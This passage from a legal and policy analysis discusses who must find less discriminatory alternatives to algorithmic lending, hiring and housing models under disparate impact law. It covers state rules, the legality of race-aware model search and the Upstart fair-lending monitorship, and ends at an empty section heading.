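Some legal scholars think the law needs no new duty. Selmi, in *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law*, expects algorithms to discriminate less than the interviewers and loan officers they replace, and expects courts to deal with the exceptions. Critics fear that a company will insist that its model works while admitting it does not know how. Selmi calls this a "trust us" defence and finds no disparate impact case in which a court accepted it. Courts have also not been satisfied with correlations alone. In *Bernard v. Gulf Oil* (1988), an appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge even though the employer's evidence showed correlations of 0.22 to 0.51.

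Selmi's best argument is that a plaintiff cannot propose changes to a model that nobody can explain, so a court that accepted the "trust us" defence would in effect abolish the third step, which Congress wrote into the statute. If one side must always win when a model is inscrutable, Selmi would rather it were the plaintiff. He also dismisses the problem of trade secrets, because judges routinely limit who may see confidential material and how they may use it.

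This argument helps plaintiffs against inscrutable models, which Selmi himself considers a small minority. It helps much less against a lender whose scorecard anyone can read. That lender can explain its inputs and show that they predict default, and the plaintiff then has to produce a better scorecard. Selmi concedes in a footnote that expecting plaintiffs to develop their own algorithm seems to impose a burden that "exceeds what the law intended". Black and colleagues give a similar reason for a duty to search. Some alternatives need no new model. Plaintiffs in employment cases have proposed treating everyone within a band of test scores as equal, instead of ranking people by single points. A rejected borrower could similarly propose a lower cut-off, but would need the lender's data to show how that would affect the disparity and profit.

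Kim and Eisler (2026) are even more optimistic about the doctrine, arguing in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that it works better for algorithms than for human decision-makers. A model applies the same criteria to everyone, so its results are easy to compare statistically. Anyone with access can test alternatives by rerunning it with a changed input. A model is also easier to identify as the practice being challenged than the discretion of many managers. In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case called the company's recommendation system a "unified policy" when she gave preliminary approval for applicants to sue together.

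Kim and Eisler blame the lack of successful lawsuits on missing information. Many applicants do not know that an algorithm assessed them, and those who do know see only their own result. Fair housing groups have long used testers who pose as renters to detect discrimination, and Kim and Eisler would also have testers submit invented applications to algorithms. They would require employers, lenders and landlords to report their algorithms' outcomes by protected group, much as many employers already report the race and sex of their workforce. They would also give regulators a right to see aggregate results, but not source code.

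Kim and Eisler's reforms would help most at the first step and least at the third, where people without the model and its data lack the most information. Outcome reports would reveal the invented lender's selection rates of 60% and 45%, but not whether another model could do better. Testers who varied the income and debts on their applications could learn a good deal about how the lender scores people, but not which real applicants repay, so they could not show that a proposed alternative is accurate. Kim and Eisler call concrete alternatives "routine" with an algorithm, but this is true only for someone who has the model and its data.

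### Estimating the best trade-off from small models

In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen and colleagues propose that a plaintiff could show that a less discriminatory model exists without building one as large as the defendant's.

Every possible model can be plotted as a point on a chart, with its disparity on one axis and its prediction error, or loss, on the other. The points with the lowest achievable loss at each level of disparity form a curve called the Pareto frontier. Reducing the disparity of a model on the frontier makes its predictions worse. If the defendant's model is well away from the frontier, another model could be both less discriminatory and at least as accurate.

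The usual way to find the frontier is to train many models with different penalties for disparity, which would be even more expensive than training one alternative. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for the frontier that lets the plaintiff work with small models and extrapolate. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{loss}(\Delta) = C_1 + \frac{C_2}{N^{C_3}} + \frac{C_2}{D^{C_4}} + h(\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the groups, $N$ is the number of model parameters (the values that training adjusts), and $D$ is the number of training records. The function $h$ gives the curve its shape and contains three more constants. A larger model or more training data moves the whole curve down without changing its shape, so a plaintiff can learn the shape from small models and calculate how far down the curve moves for a large one.

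Suppose a plaintiff trains small models with 10,000 parameters on 10,000 records and finds that the lowest loss at a gap of 8 points is 0.360. The plaintiff estimates from further small models that $C_2$ is 2 and both exponents are 0.5, so the two size terms add up to 0.040. For a defendant's model with a million parameters and a million records, they add up to 0.004, so the frontier at 8 points should be 0.036 lower, at 0.324. If the defendant's model has a gap of 15 points and a loss of 0.330, the plaintiff can argue that a model of the same size could nearly halve the gap and predict slightly better.

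The plaintiff would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. The defendant would have to supply everything except perhaps the test data, which both sides should already have from the first two steps. This is much less information than the full model and its training records, and it is harder to withhold as a trade secret.

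Cen and colleagues calculate that as few as seven small models could be enough, because the formula has seven unknown constants. The seven models would have to differ in size as well as in disparity, or the plaintiff could not work out how loss falls with size, and there would be no spare results for checking the fit. The researchers' own tests used hundreds of models. They generated 10,000 artificial people with 20 inputs each, tried 100 penalties, and trained three models with each penalty. One set of constants fitted the frontiers of several model sizes well, though imperfectly. The researchers kept the amount of data fixed and did not test the method on real loans, tenants or job applicants.

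The theory also assumes that the inputs contain no information about a person's group and that the model receives the group directly. In lending, the inputs correlate with race, but lenders generally may not use race itself. The formula still fitted in experiments that dropped the assumption about the inputs, which is encouraging but needs confirming on real data. The formula also measures the gap between the groups' average scores. If the plaintiff has proved a gap in approvals, narrowing the gap in average scores may not reduce it.

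Cen and colleagues describe the method as conservative because the models a plaintiff trains cannot be better than the true frontier. The extrapolation makes this less certain, since several sets of constants can fit the same small models. They suggest that a plaintiff might choose a curve lying entirely below the observed points, but such a curve may exaggerate what is achievable.

Even a sound estimate would leave an employment plaintiff with a legal problem, because Title VII requires the employer to have refused the alternative, and the estimate does not identify a model the employer could adopt. Cen and colleagues do not know whether courts would accept the estimate as proof, but they suggest that it could at least support a request for access to the model, which seems its most realistic use. An auditor could likewise use it to decide whether to demand an expensive search for an alternative.

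### State and city rules

Some state authorities have already shifted part of the work to the company. New York's Department of Financial Services did so for insurers in a July 2024 circular letter, summarised in *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance* (Gaul and Potesky, 2024). The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights did so for housing in its *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), effective 15 December 2025. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office imposed testing on one company, the student lender Earnest, through a settlement set out in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which covers automated hiring tools, is much narrower.

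| | Disparity | Justification | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, insurance | The insurer checks for "disproportionate adverse effects" on similarly situated customers | The insurer finds a "legitimate and lawful rationale" or changes its model | The insurer conducts a "documented search" and repeats it at least annually |
| New Jersey, housing | The complainant shows a "disproportionately negative effect" | The housing provider shows that the practice is "necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest" | The housing provider shows that "there is not a less discriminatory alternative" |
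| New Jersey, employment | As in housing | The employer makes the same showing, which here means that the practice is job related and a business necessity | The complainant shows that an alternative exists |
| Massachusetts, Earnest | The lender tests its models annually and after any "trigger event" | The lender must "ensure compliance" with fair lending law | No express duty to search |
| New York City, hiring | An annual bias audit compares selection rates | None | None |

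New York's circular is the closest of these to an audit specification, because the insurer carries out all three steps itself, before launch and regularly afterwards. An insurer that finds a less discriminatory method should adopt it and start again from the first step. If the invented lender were an insurer with the same figures, it would switch to the alternative, find a remaining gap of 8 points, and search again. The process ends when the insurer finds no disproportionate effect, or when it has a good reason for the effect and can't find a less discriminatory method.

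Gaul and Potesky note that the New York circular sets no statistical threshold for discrimination, and as they describe it, the circular gives no rule for how long an insurer must search for an alternative. Colorado's insurance regulator was still trying to settle on suitable measures when they wrote. The New York circular is stricter about vendors. An insurer may not rely solely on a vendor's assurances, and its contracts should, where possible, give it audit rights or access to qualified auditors' reports.

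New Jersey's rules put the burden of proof about alternatives on the complainant in employment cases and on the respondent in housing cases. Suppose a property company uses one model to choose tenants and another to hire staff. Both models produce disparities that need justification, the company has a good justification for each, and nobody has looked for an alternative to either. The hiring model passes unless the complainant finds a less discriminatory one, but the tenant model fails because the company has no evidence that there isn't one.

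The housing rule appears to require a housing provider to prove a negative, but the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights says the provider can meet it by identifying "what policy or practice options it considered" and explaining its choice. In practice, this comes close to the duty that Black and colleagues want. However, a landlord could list two poor options and reject both. The rules require empirical evidence from whichever side has the burden, so a landlord should have to produce test results as well as reasons.

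The Division's first draft counted an alternative only if it was "equally effective", according to the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Division on Civil Rights Proposes Changes to its Proposed Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2024). The final rules omit those words. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025) says both this change and the housing burden are concerns for covered companies. That concern is reasonable because a landlord must now rule out alternatives that are somewhat less effective, and the rules don't specify how much less. Much of the rest was already state law, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025), though the law firm thinks the rules signal that the Division may focus on AI hiring tools and automated screening.

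The rules also allow a complainant to challenge a policy that a company has approved or announced but not yet put into use. Options the company is still debating internally cannot be challenged, so developers can compare models before they choose one.

Massachusetts alleged that the student loan lender Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, and treated this as part of an unfair business practice under consumer protection law. The state also objected to Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate in refinancing decisions until September 2017. This rate, the average default rate among borrowers from an applicant's college, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denied breaking the law but agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student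 Loan Lender*, 2025).

The lender must now test its models every year and after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep an inventory of each model's training data, parameters, dates of use and test results, and must give the state raw data on Massachusetts customers on request. For this one company, the state has obtained more than the audit right that Kim and Eisler propose. The settlement also bars the Cohort Default Rate and a ranking of schools from all future models, but it does not expressly require Earnest to search for less discriminatory models. The state chose one alternative in advance by removing these two inputs, and a retrained model may recover some of their effect from related information. Earnest must "retrain, or otherwise modify" its models to comply with the law, which might require a search if a test revealed a disparity.

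New York City's law covers only the first step of the test. An employer whose tool selects one group at 40% of another's rate can publish that figure, keep using the tool and still comply with the audit law. The figure could help a rejected applicant begin a Title VII claim, so the law supplies some of the information that Kim and Eisler find missing, but that information does not show whether the employer had a better tool available.

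Other states are also acting while federal agencies withdraw. Kim and Eisler cite an Illinois law that forbids employers to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination". The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association, lists Illinois and New Jersey among the states preserving or strengthening disparate impact liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. It adds that New York has reminded lenders that state fair lending law still applies. The September guidance from fourteen attorneys general maintains the risk of a lawsuit, but promising to enforce existing law does not by itself change who has to find the alternative.

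### Who loses when evidence is missing

An audit may have no plaintiff, so an auditor who copies the court's rule for the third step will pass every model that nobody has tried to improve. In an audit, the burden of proof can only mean the verdict the auditor gives when the evidence is missing or inconclusive. The table compares three rules for a model that has a disparity and a sound justification.

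| What happened | An outsider must prove an alternative | The company must prove that none exists | The company must prove that it searched reasonably |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company never searched | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| It searched well and found nothing | Pass | Usually fail | Pass |
| It found an equally good, less discriminatory model and kept the old one | Fail, if the outsider finds out | Fail | Fail |
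| It withheld the data that a search would need | Pass | Fail | Fail |

An auditor should use the third rule. The first rewards ignorance and secrecy, and the second would fail most honest companies, because even the exact method of Gillis and colleagues cannot rule out every better model.

To judge whether a search was reasonable, the auditor can start by checking for four processes that Black and colleagues consider essential. The company needs a way to collect or infer data on applicants' groups, a way to test for disparities before and after launch, a search that includes a written reason for stopping, and a procedure for deciding when to adopt the alternatives it finds. If the company lacks one of these or will not disclose how it works, Black and colleagues would presume that the company has failed in its duty. Having all four is not enough, since a company could carry them out badly.

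Missing evidence should count against a company that could have produced it. A lender that deleted its records or refused to share them should lose. If a protected group is too small to measure reliably, the company is not to blame, and the result for that group stays inconclusive. When a vendor refuses to help, the auditor should fail the vendor on its search for alternatives but still assess whether the landlord or employer tried the settings and rival products available to it.

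The consequences of the two possible mistakes also favour this rule. If the invented lender could train a model for $100, a search through 60 models would cost $6,000, plus staff time. If the lender already had the best model, the auditor's demand would waste that money and time. If it could have found the alternative but never looked, 200 fewer people in group B would get loans among every 10,000 applicants, although 120 more in group A would. Because a search is so cheap, a company that fails only for lack of one should get a deadline to carry it out before it has to withdraw the model.

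The auditor should not treat this verdict as a finding that the company broke the law. Neither Title VII nor HUD's 2013 rule makes a failure to search unlawful in itself. But a New Jersey landlord who likewise had no record of a search would probably lose once a complainant had proved a disparity, and a New York insurer without one would be ignoring its regulator's guidance.

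## Whether the search may use race or sex

To search for a less discriminatory model, a company must know or estimate the race or sex of each person in its records. Critics object that acting on this information means treating people differently because of race or sex, which is disparate treatment. If they are right, the third step of the test requires companies to break one part of the law to obey another. Whether they are right depends on how the company uses the information.

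### Four uses of group data

| Use | What the invented lender does | Does an applicant's group affect the applicant's own score? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring outcomes | Calculates that it approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B | No |
| Choosing among finished models | Adopts the alternative because its gap is 8 points instead of 15 | No |
| Shaping training | Adds a penalty for the gap, so that training favours formulas with a smaller one | Not directly, but the formula may reward inputs that reveal the group |
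| Setting the decision for an individual | Uses a lower cut-off or a separate formula for group B | Yes |

Measuring outcomes by race or sex carries the least legal risk. In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), a federal court in Texas rejected a challenge to the census question about race because collecting such information differs from using it to decide how to treat someone (Deborah Hellman, *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, 2020).

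The lender needs group data to choose between its two finished models, but neither formula uses an applicant's group, so changing the group recorded on a file would not change the score. Some applicants would still lose out if the lender switched to the alternative, which would approve 120 fewer people in group A and 200 more in group B.

A training penalty also leaves the applicant's group out of the final formula. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) says that vendors of hiring software advertise this approach, probably to signal that they comply with the law. But a model can learn to favour a group through other inputs. Suppose that living in certain neighbourhoods doesn't help predict whether someone will repay, and that most people who live there belong to group B. Ordinary training would give the address no weight. Training with a heavy penalty might add 20 points for living there, because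 that bonus would go mostly to group B and narrow the gap between the groups.

The simplest way to set decisions by group is to give each group its own cut-off. Suppose the lender's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 50 points, and its cut-off is 600. Lowering the cut-off to 581 for group B alone would raise that group's approval rate to 60%. The lender would then approve an applicant from group B who scored 590 and reject one from group A with the same score. Kim and Hellman both defend some uses of race in algorithms, but neither defends separate cut-offs.

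### The case against using group data

The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided under Title VII. New Haven gave its firefighters promotion exams. On the captain exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates. On the lieutenant exam, the pass rates were 58.1% for white candidates, 31.6% for Black candidates and 20% for Hispanic candidates. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued the city for disparate treatment.

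The Court ruled for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, which the city could excuse only with a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. The pass rates were well below the four-fifths threshold, but that established only the first step of such a case. The city also needed strong evidence either that the exams were not job related or that it was refusing an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. It had neither, and had never asked the exams' developer for the validity report provided for in their contract. An employer therefore takes a serious risk if it acts on a disparity alone, and is much better placed to defend a change if it has already examined its justification and tested alternatives.

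Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race or sex. New Haven argued that it could have treated candidates as tied if their scores rounded to the same whole number, which would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible for promotion. The Court replied that adopting this method after seeing the results, to make minority scores look higher, would have broken the ban. Kim doubts that the ban covers every model that draws on work history instead of marking answers. The ban does not apply to lending, but a lender that used separate cut-offs for each race would still be committing disparate treatment.

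In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The universities had argued that an applicant's race could help but never hurt. The Court answered that places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for the rest. In a passage that HUD quotes, it also said that equal protection "cannot mean one thing when applied to one individual and something else" for a person of another colour. The ruling applies most directly to decisions about individuals, because the universities considered each applicant's own race. The Court did not decide whether an institution may choose between neutral rules by comparing their effects on racial groups.

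HUD draws a much broader conclusion in its August 2026 proposal on Title VI. It argues that the threat of liability coerces organisations into racial balancing, much as the Office of Legal Counsel argued about employers. It adds that the racial categories typically used in these comparisons are arbitrary.

This danger is real if liability depends on a ratio alone. A vendor that removes inputs from a hiring model until it passes the four-fifths rule, without asking why those inputs matter, comes close to what HUD fears. But under the three-step test, a disparity is lawful if the company can justify it and no alternative would serve the same purpose. The hypothetical lender can cut its gap from 15 points to 8 with a formula that ignores race, and the test does not require it to remove the remaining 8 points if doing so would harm its business. HUD underestimates how often an organisation can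 reduce a disparity while judging everyone by the same rule.

### Why employers avoid alternatives

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, King and Wang (2023) describe the conflict from an employer's side. They are lawyers at Littler Mendelson, which represents employers, and they found no case in which a plaintiff ultimately won by proving a less discriminatory alternative. In *Erdman v. City of Madison* (2022), for example, the judge accepted that another physical test for firefighters might exclude fewer women. The city still won, partly because it had designed its test for local conditions and equipment, and partly because the other test might admit more recruits who would later fail their training.

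An employer would have to adopt such an alternative if a plaintiff proved it, but white or male applicants might sue for disparate treatment if the employer adopted it voluntarily. A cautious employer therefore has a reason to keep its current test and wait. King and Wang think this helps explain why even well-meaning employers have been reluctant to change.

King and Wang propose constraining how the model is trained. An employer whose workforce is 30% women could have its software consider only models that would have selected at least 30% women from past records, and choose the most accurate of these. They say this is not a quota because the employer does not apply the 30% figure to real applicants. If the chosen model is about as accurate as the current method, the employer has evidence that refusing to adopt it would risk liability, which could satisfy *Ricci*.

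The difference from a quota is smaller than they suggest. If the software settles on a model that just meets the constraint, and new applicants resemble past ones, the share of women among 1,000 people selected will usually be between 27% and 33%. The employer will have aimed for a number and roughly reached it. It would be safer to limit the loss in performance instead, for instance by looking for the smallest gap that costs no more than 1% of profit. That loss would then determine where the search stops, whatever the share of women turns out to be.

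King and Wang also acknowledge that no court has said how close in accuracy an alternative must be. Statistical significance would be an awkward standard. A large employer has enough data that even a trivial loss of accuracy could be statistically significant, and the employer would then lose its strong basis in evidence for switching.

### Whether the search is discrimination at all

Some scholars ask whether the law permits race-aware model building as a form of affirmative action. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (Bent 2020) looks mainly to Title VII, while *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang 2020) considers the constitutional limits on government. Both routes are difficult. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court let a company reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers, who made up 39% of the local labour force but less than 2% of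 the plant's skilled craft workers. The Court stressed that the programme was temporary and that no white workers lost their jobs because of it. A lender would first have to persuade a court to extend *Weber* from jobs to credit. A government body following Ho and Xiang would have to show that its own past discrimination contributed to the disparity, and few governments want to collect that evidence.

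Kim thinks these scholars should first ask whether a company has discriminated, because it needs no special defence if it has not. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, a man lost a promotion to a woman after his employer advertised the job nationally to attract a more diverse pool of candidates. The Eighth Circuit found no discrimination because, although he had faced more competition, the employer had not chosen between the candidates by sex. Kim reasons similarly about repairs to a model's data or target. If supervisors underrate Black employees who are just as productive as others, a developer may remove the ratings, since white applicants have no right to benefit from biased records.

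She also argues that model multiplicity means there is no single correct model for a fairer one to depart from. Removing one person from the training records can change the result for somebody else. A rejected applicant therefore cannot easily prove that a developer who ignored race would have approved them.

This argument is weakest when a company replaces a model it already uses. Suppose the invented lender's alternative rejects 420 people in group A whom the baseline would approve, and approves 300 whom the baseline would reject. In group B, the corresponding numbers are 150 and 350. The lender still has the baseline, so any of the 420 could ask a court to have it rerun and show that they would have got a loan if the lender had not cared about the gap. The records the lender would use to prove it searched properly would also help these applicants sue.

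Kim has a better answer to the 420. She argues that a race-aware choice need not affect everyone in a group the same way. The new formula used the same inputs for all applicants. It turned down 150 people in group B who would also have preferred the old formula, and it helped 300 people in group A. Kim's answer seems right, but she knew of no court decision on the point when she wrote. She also wrote before the Harvard ruling and relied partly on opinions by Justice Kennedy, who has left the Court.

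Kim is much less confident about training that removes disparities automatically, and calls its legal status "quite uncertain". She thinks a company is safer if it can give a substantive reason for each change, such as unreliable data, and more vulnerable if it seems to want proportional results for their own sake. An auditor can apply this distinction by training the model with and without the penalty, then comparing the weights. The company should have to justify any input that gains influence only because of the penalty. It could not justify the 20 points for living in a mostly group B neighbourhood.

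### Changing a model before or after the results

In *Ricci*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design the test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven acted after giving its test, when many candidates had spent months studying and the city could see which races would gain and lose. Hellman and Kim conclude that a company may change its model for future applicants. Hellman notes that other scholars, including Barocas and Selbst, have read *Ricci* as forbidding changes once an employer has begun to use a model.

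Hellman and Kim have the better reading, because the Court's reasoning depended on the expectations of particular people. If the lender approved 50 applicants and then withdrew their loans because a new model had a smaller gap, it would repeat New Haven's mistake. If it used the new model only for applications received after 1 March, nobody would lose a loan already approved under the old one.

The distinction offers less protection to a company whose only aim is a racial result. Justice Scalia, who joined the majority in *Ricci*, wrote separately that an employer who designs its hiring practices to achieve a quota still discriminates intentionally, "just one step up the chain". No other justice signed his opinion, but the majority approved redesign only to give everyone a fair opportunity. That approval may not cover redesign to reach a numerical target.

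It can also be hard to say what counts as advance notice. A credit card company may score its existing customers every month to set their credit limits. A new model would then lower limits that identifiable people have been relying on. The company could avoid most of this problem by using the model for new customers and leaving existing limits alone.

### Using race to improve accuracy

Hellman defends the more controversial practice of letting an algorithm use a person's race to decide which other facts about that person matter. Her main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. If unstable housing were a useful warning sign for white defendants but a poor one for Black defendants, Hellman would let the software count it only for white defendants. She argues that this would make the software more accurate and fairer, because it would judge each person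 only by relevant facts.

Hellman compares this with a police search based on a witness's description. If a victim says the attacker was Black, the police may look for a Black suspect, and appeals courts have not treated this as racial discrimination. The police are relying on a generalisation about witnesses, not about Black people. She reasons that the software likewise relies on a generalisation about housing. She adds that race affects the prediction only indirectly, by determining which other inputs count.

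The invented lender could make a similar argument about credit histories. Suppose it approves only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Among applicants with short credit histories, 210 of 300 in group A would repay, as would 85 of 100 in group B. Without group data, the lender sees a repayment rate of 74% and rejects all 400. With group data, it could approve the 100 applicants in group B, whose repayment rate is 85%.

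But two applicants with identical files would then get different answers solely because of their group, an effect that is hard to call indirect. The Seventh Circuit has already rejected much the same idea in employment. King and Wang quote its remark in *Biondo v. City of Chicago* (2004) that the ban on adjusting test scores also forbids promoting minority candidates with lower scores on the ground that those scores predict equal success.

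Hellman considers only constitutional law, which does not govern private lenders. She notes that the Supreme Court has not ruled on the census question or on suspect descriptions, and she concludes that the matter is open. Courts may be more tolerant of the use of sex than of race. Hellman cites a 2016 decision in which Wisconsin's highest court rejected a due process challenge to a crime-prediction tool that used a defendant's sex, because including sex made the tool more accurate.

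An auditor should not recommend this to a lender, because federal lending rules generally keep race and sex out of credit scores. The lender could instead collect more information about everyone with a short credit history, such as whether they pay their rent on time. That might identify many of the 85 good borrowers in group B and some of the 210 in group A.

### The Montgomery County case

The Supreme Court may soon say more about neutral rules that an institution chooses with their racial effects in mind. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*. The case concerns a lottery for places at four selective public middle schools in Maryland, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court to hear Maryland case involving race in school admissions*. The association claims that the policy unlawfully discriminates against Asian American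 students. The school board says in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that it adopted the policy in response to the pandemic.

The lower courts ruled for the board, pointing out that Asian American students made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied. The Supreme Court will decide whether someone who challenges a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must show an "aggregate disparate impact", meaning that the targeted group made up a smaller share of those admitted than of those who applied.

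The law professor Ilya Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, thinks the lower courts' approach is badly wrong. (His wife represented the plaintiffs in an earlier case on which that approach is based.) He objects that a school board could deliberately reduce a group's numbers and still win in court. Suppose a group made up 20% of applicants and 40% of those admitted, and a board changed its rules to cut the group's share of admissions to 25%. The group would lose more than a third of its places but have no claim, because its share of admissions would still be higher than its share of applicants. The objection is strong because comparing admissions with the applicant pool does not measure the effect of the change.

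The same comparison would protect nearly every less discriminatory model. Group A makes up 60% of the invented lender's applicants and receives about 67% of the loans under the baseline and 63.5% under the alternative. Because 63.5% is still above its share of applicants, a court using the lower courts' approach would find no harm to group A. The same is true of any alternative that narrows the gap without reversing it. If the Supreme Court instead allows a comparison with the old rule, group A could point to its 120 lost loans, but it would still have to prove intent. For neutral rules, the Court has required proof that an institution acted because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

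The association is suing a public body for intentional discrimination under the Constitution. The Court has agreed to decide only what effect the association must prove, not whether the Fair Housing Act or Title VII may impose disparate impact liability. PRRAC (2026), a civil rights group, notes that the board's policy could survive even if the association wins on this question. The group is more worried that the justices will comment on race-neutral efforts to promote diversity in general, including in housing. The ruling could also affect how disparate impact works in employment, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

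Until the Court rules, a lender that adopts a less discriminatory model should record its reasons at the time. A memo saying that the lender wanted fewer borrowers from group A would be strong evidence of unlawful intent. Test results showing that the alternative served the lender's purpose with a smaller disparity would support a lawful explanation. The lender should also keep group data away from staff who decide applications, so that nobody can later claim a loan officer used it.

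## A complete audit: the monitoring of Upstart's lending model

Upstart is an online company that uses a machine-learning model to decide, for partner banks, who gets a consumer loan and at what interest rate. From December 2020 to March 2024, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored the model for discrimination, following the three-step disparate impact test. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021) was the first of four public reports with that title. The others came out in November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024.

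The monitoring grew out of a February 2020 report in which the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, complained about how Upstart treated applicants from different colleges. The group had requested loan quotes on Upstart's website for an invented 24-year-old in New York, changing only the college. On a $30,000 loan, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, would have paid $3,499 more than a graduate of New York University. Upstart replied that its model and the applicant's credit report had both changed while the group was collecting quotes, and that these changes explained about half of the differences. But Upstart was also sorting about 2,700 colleges into eight tiers, mainly by their students' average entrance-test scores, and more than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half.

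Upstart stopped using the test scores before the monitoring began and grouped colleges by their graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted these incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. This adjustment creates a legal risk, because two applicants whose colleges have the same average graduate income can get different scores depending on the colleges' racial make-up. The monitor never measured the effect of these changes, so we can't tell from the audit whether the original tiers caused a disparity.

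### The agreement

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, joined the Student Borrower Protection Center in negotiating with Upstart. The Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) required Upstart to pay up to $1.75 million for the monitoring and did not allow the monitor's fee to depend on its conclusions. Upstart had to supply the data and documents needed for the tests, but it could withhold source code and similar secrets unless the monitor decided it reasonably needed them.

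Upstart also promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. In return, the two groups promised not to sue it over fair lending while the agreement lasted. The monitor had final control over the text of its reports, but could not publish Upstart's score on any test. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and regain their freedom to sue, but nobody could ask a court to enforce Upstart's promise to adopt the recommendations.

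### What the monitor tested

Upstart's model works in three stages. Machine learning first predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early. A pricing program turns those predictions into an interest rate. Upstart then offers the loan if the rate is within a partner bank's limit, and otherwise rejects the applicant.

The monitor tested all three stages but did not examine marketing. In its first round, it gave every applicant the same loan amount and term, and used the limits of one large partner bank that accepted the highest interest rates. The monitor acknowledged that a stricter bank might reject more of the applicants to whom the model gives high rates, which would increase the disparity in approvals. It excluded anyone whom every partner bank would have refused before the model ran, after checking that this barely changed the mix of applicants by race, sex and age.

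Upstart supplied estimates of each applicant's race and sex. The race estimates were BISG probabilities, based on surnames and addresses, which the monitor used as weights. The sex estimates were based on first names. The table shows the thresholds the monitor applied at each step.

| Step | What the monitor measured | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity in approvals | Adverse impact ratio | Below 0.90 and statistically significant |
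| Disparity in interest rates | Standardised mean difference | Above 0.30 and statistically significant |
| Justification | Nothing | The monitor assumed that Upstart could justify the model |
| Accuracy of an alternative | Average prediction error | Within one standard error of the baseline's |
| Effect of an alternative on other groups | The same measures of disparity | No new disparity beyond the thresholds, and no significant worsening of an existing one |

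The monitor chose 0.90 instead of four-fifths because developers can change an automated model and measure the result far more easily than an employer can redesign a hiring test. The threshold also keeps a trivial loss for one group from ruling out a model that brings a large gain for another. In the monitor's example, an alternative model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

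The monitor did not adjust the comparison for creditworthiness, because doing so would have assumed that the usual credit criteria were justified. At the second step, however, it assumed that the whole model was justified, which later made the dispute over alternatives harder to resolve.

### Inputs that might stand in for race, sex or age

A lender that uses an input solely or largely because it is a proxy for race risks committing disparate treatment, so the monitor looked for such proxies separately. It trained simple models to identify a borrower's group from Upstart's inputs and compared them with random guesses weighted by group size. It scored both by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most members of a group and rarely assigns other people to it.

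| Characteristic | Random guessing | Best model using Upstart's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 |

The monitor concluded that the inputs reveal age but do not reveal race or sex to any important degree. It gave no threshold for this comparison, and the improvement of 0.10 for sex is not obviously small. It used a threshold for individual inputs, an "information value" of 0.3, and no input reached it for race or sex.

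The result for race calls for some caution because the monitor's models predicted labels that were themselves guesses from surnames and addresses, and errors in those labels limit how well any model can score. No single input was a strong proxy for race, but information about race was spread across many inputs, and weak proxies can be strong in combination. When the monitor combined overlapping inputs into components, it had to remove about 200 components before its model did no better than random guessing. The monitor also warned that machine learning may combine inputs into new variables that these tests could not detect.

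Several inputs predicted whether a borrower was 62 or over, including the year of the borrower's latest degree. The monitor retrained Upstart's model on younger borrowers alone and on older borrowers alone, with and without these inputs. Removing them made a small but statistically significant difference to accuracy in at least one case, so the monitor concluded that they did more than separate older people from younger ones. But this test doesn't rule out that the inputs were only proxies for age, since an input could still separate 25-year-olds from 60-year-olds within the younger group. The monitor advised Upstart to lower the number of years since graduation beyond which it treats everyone alike, and Upstart agreed.

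### The disparity in approvals

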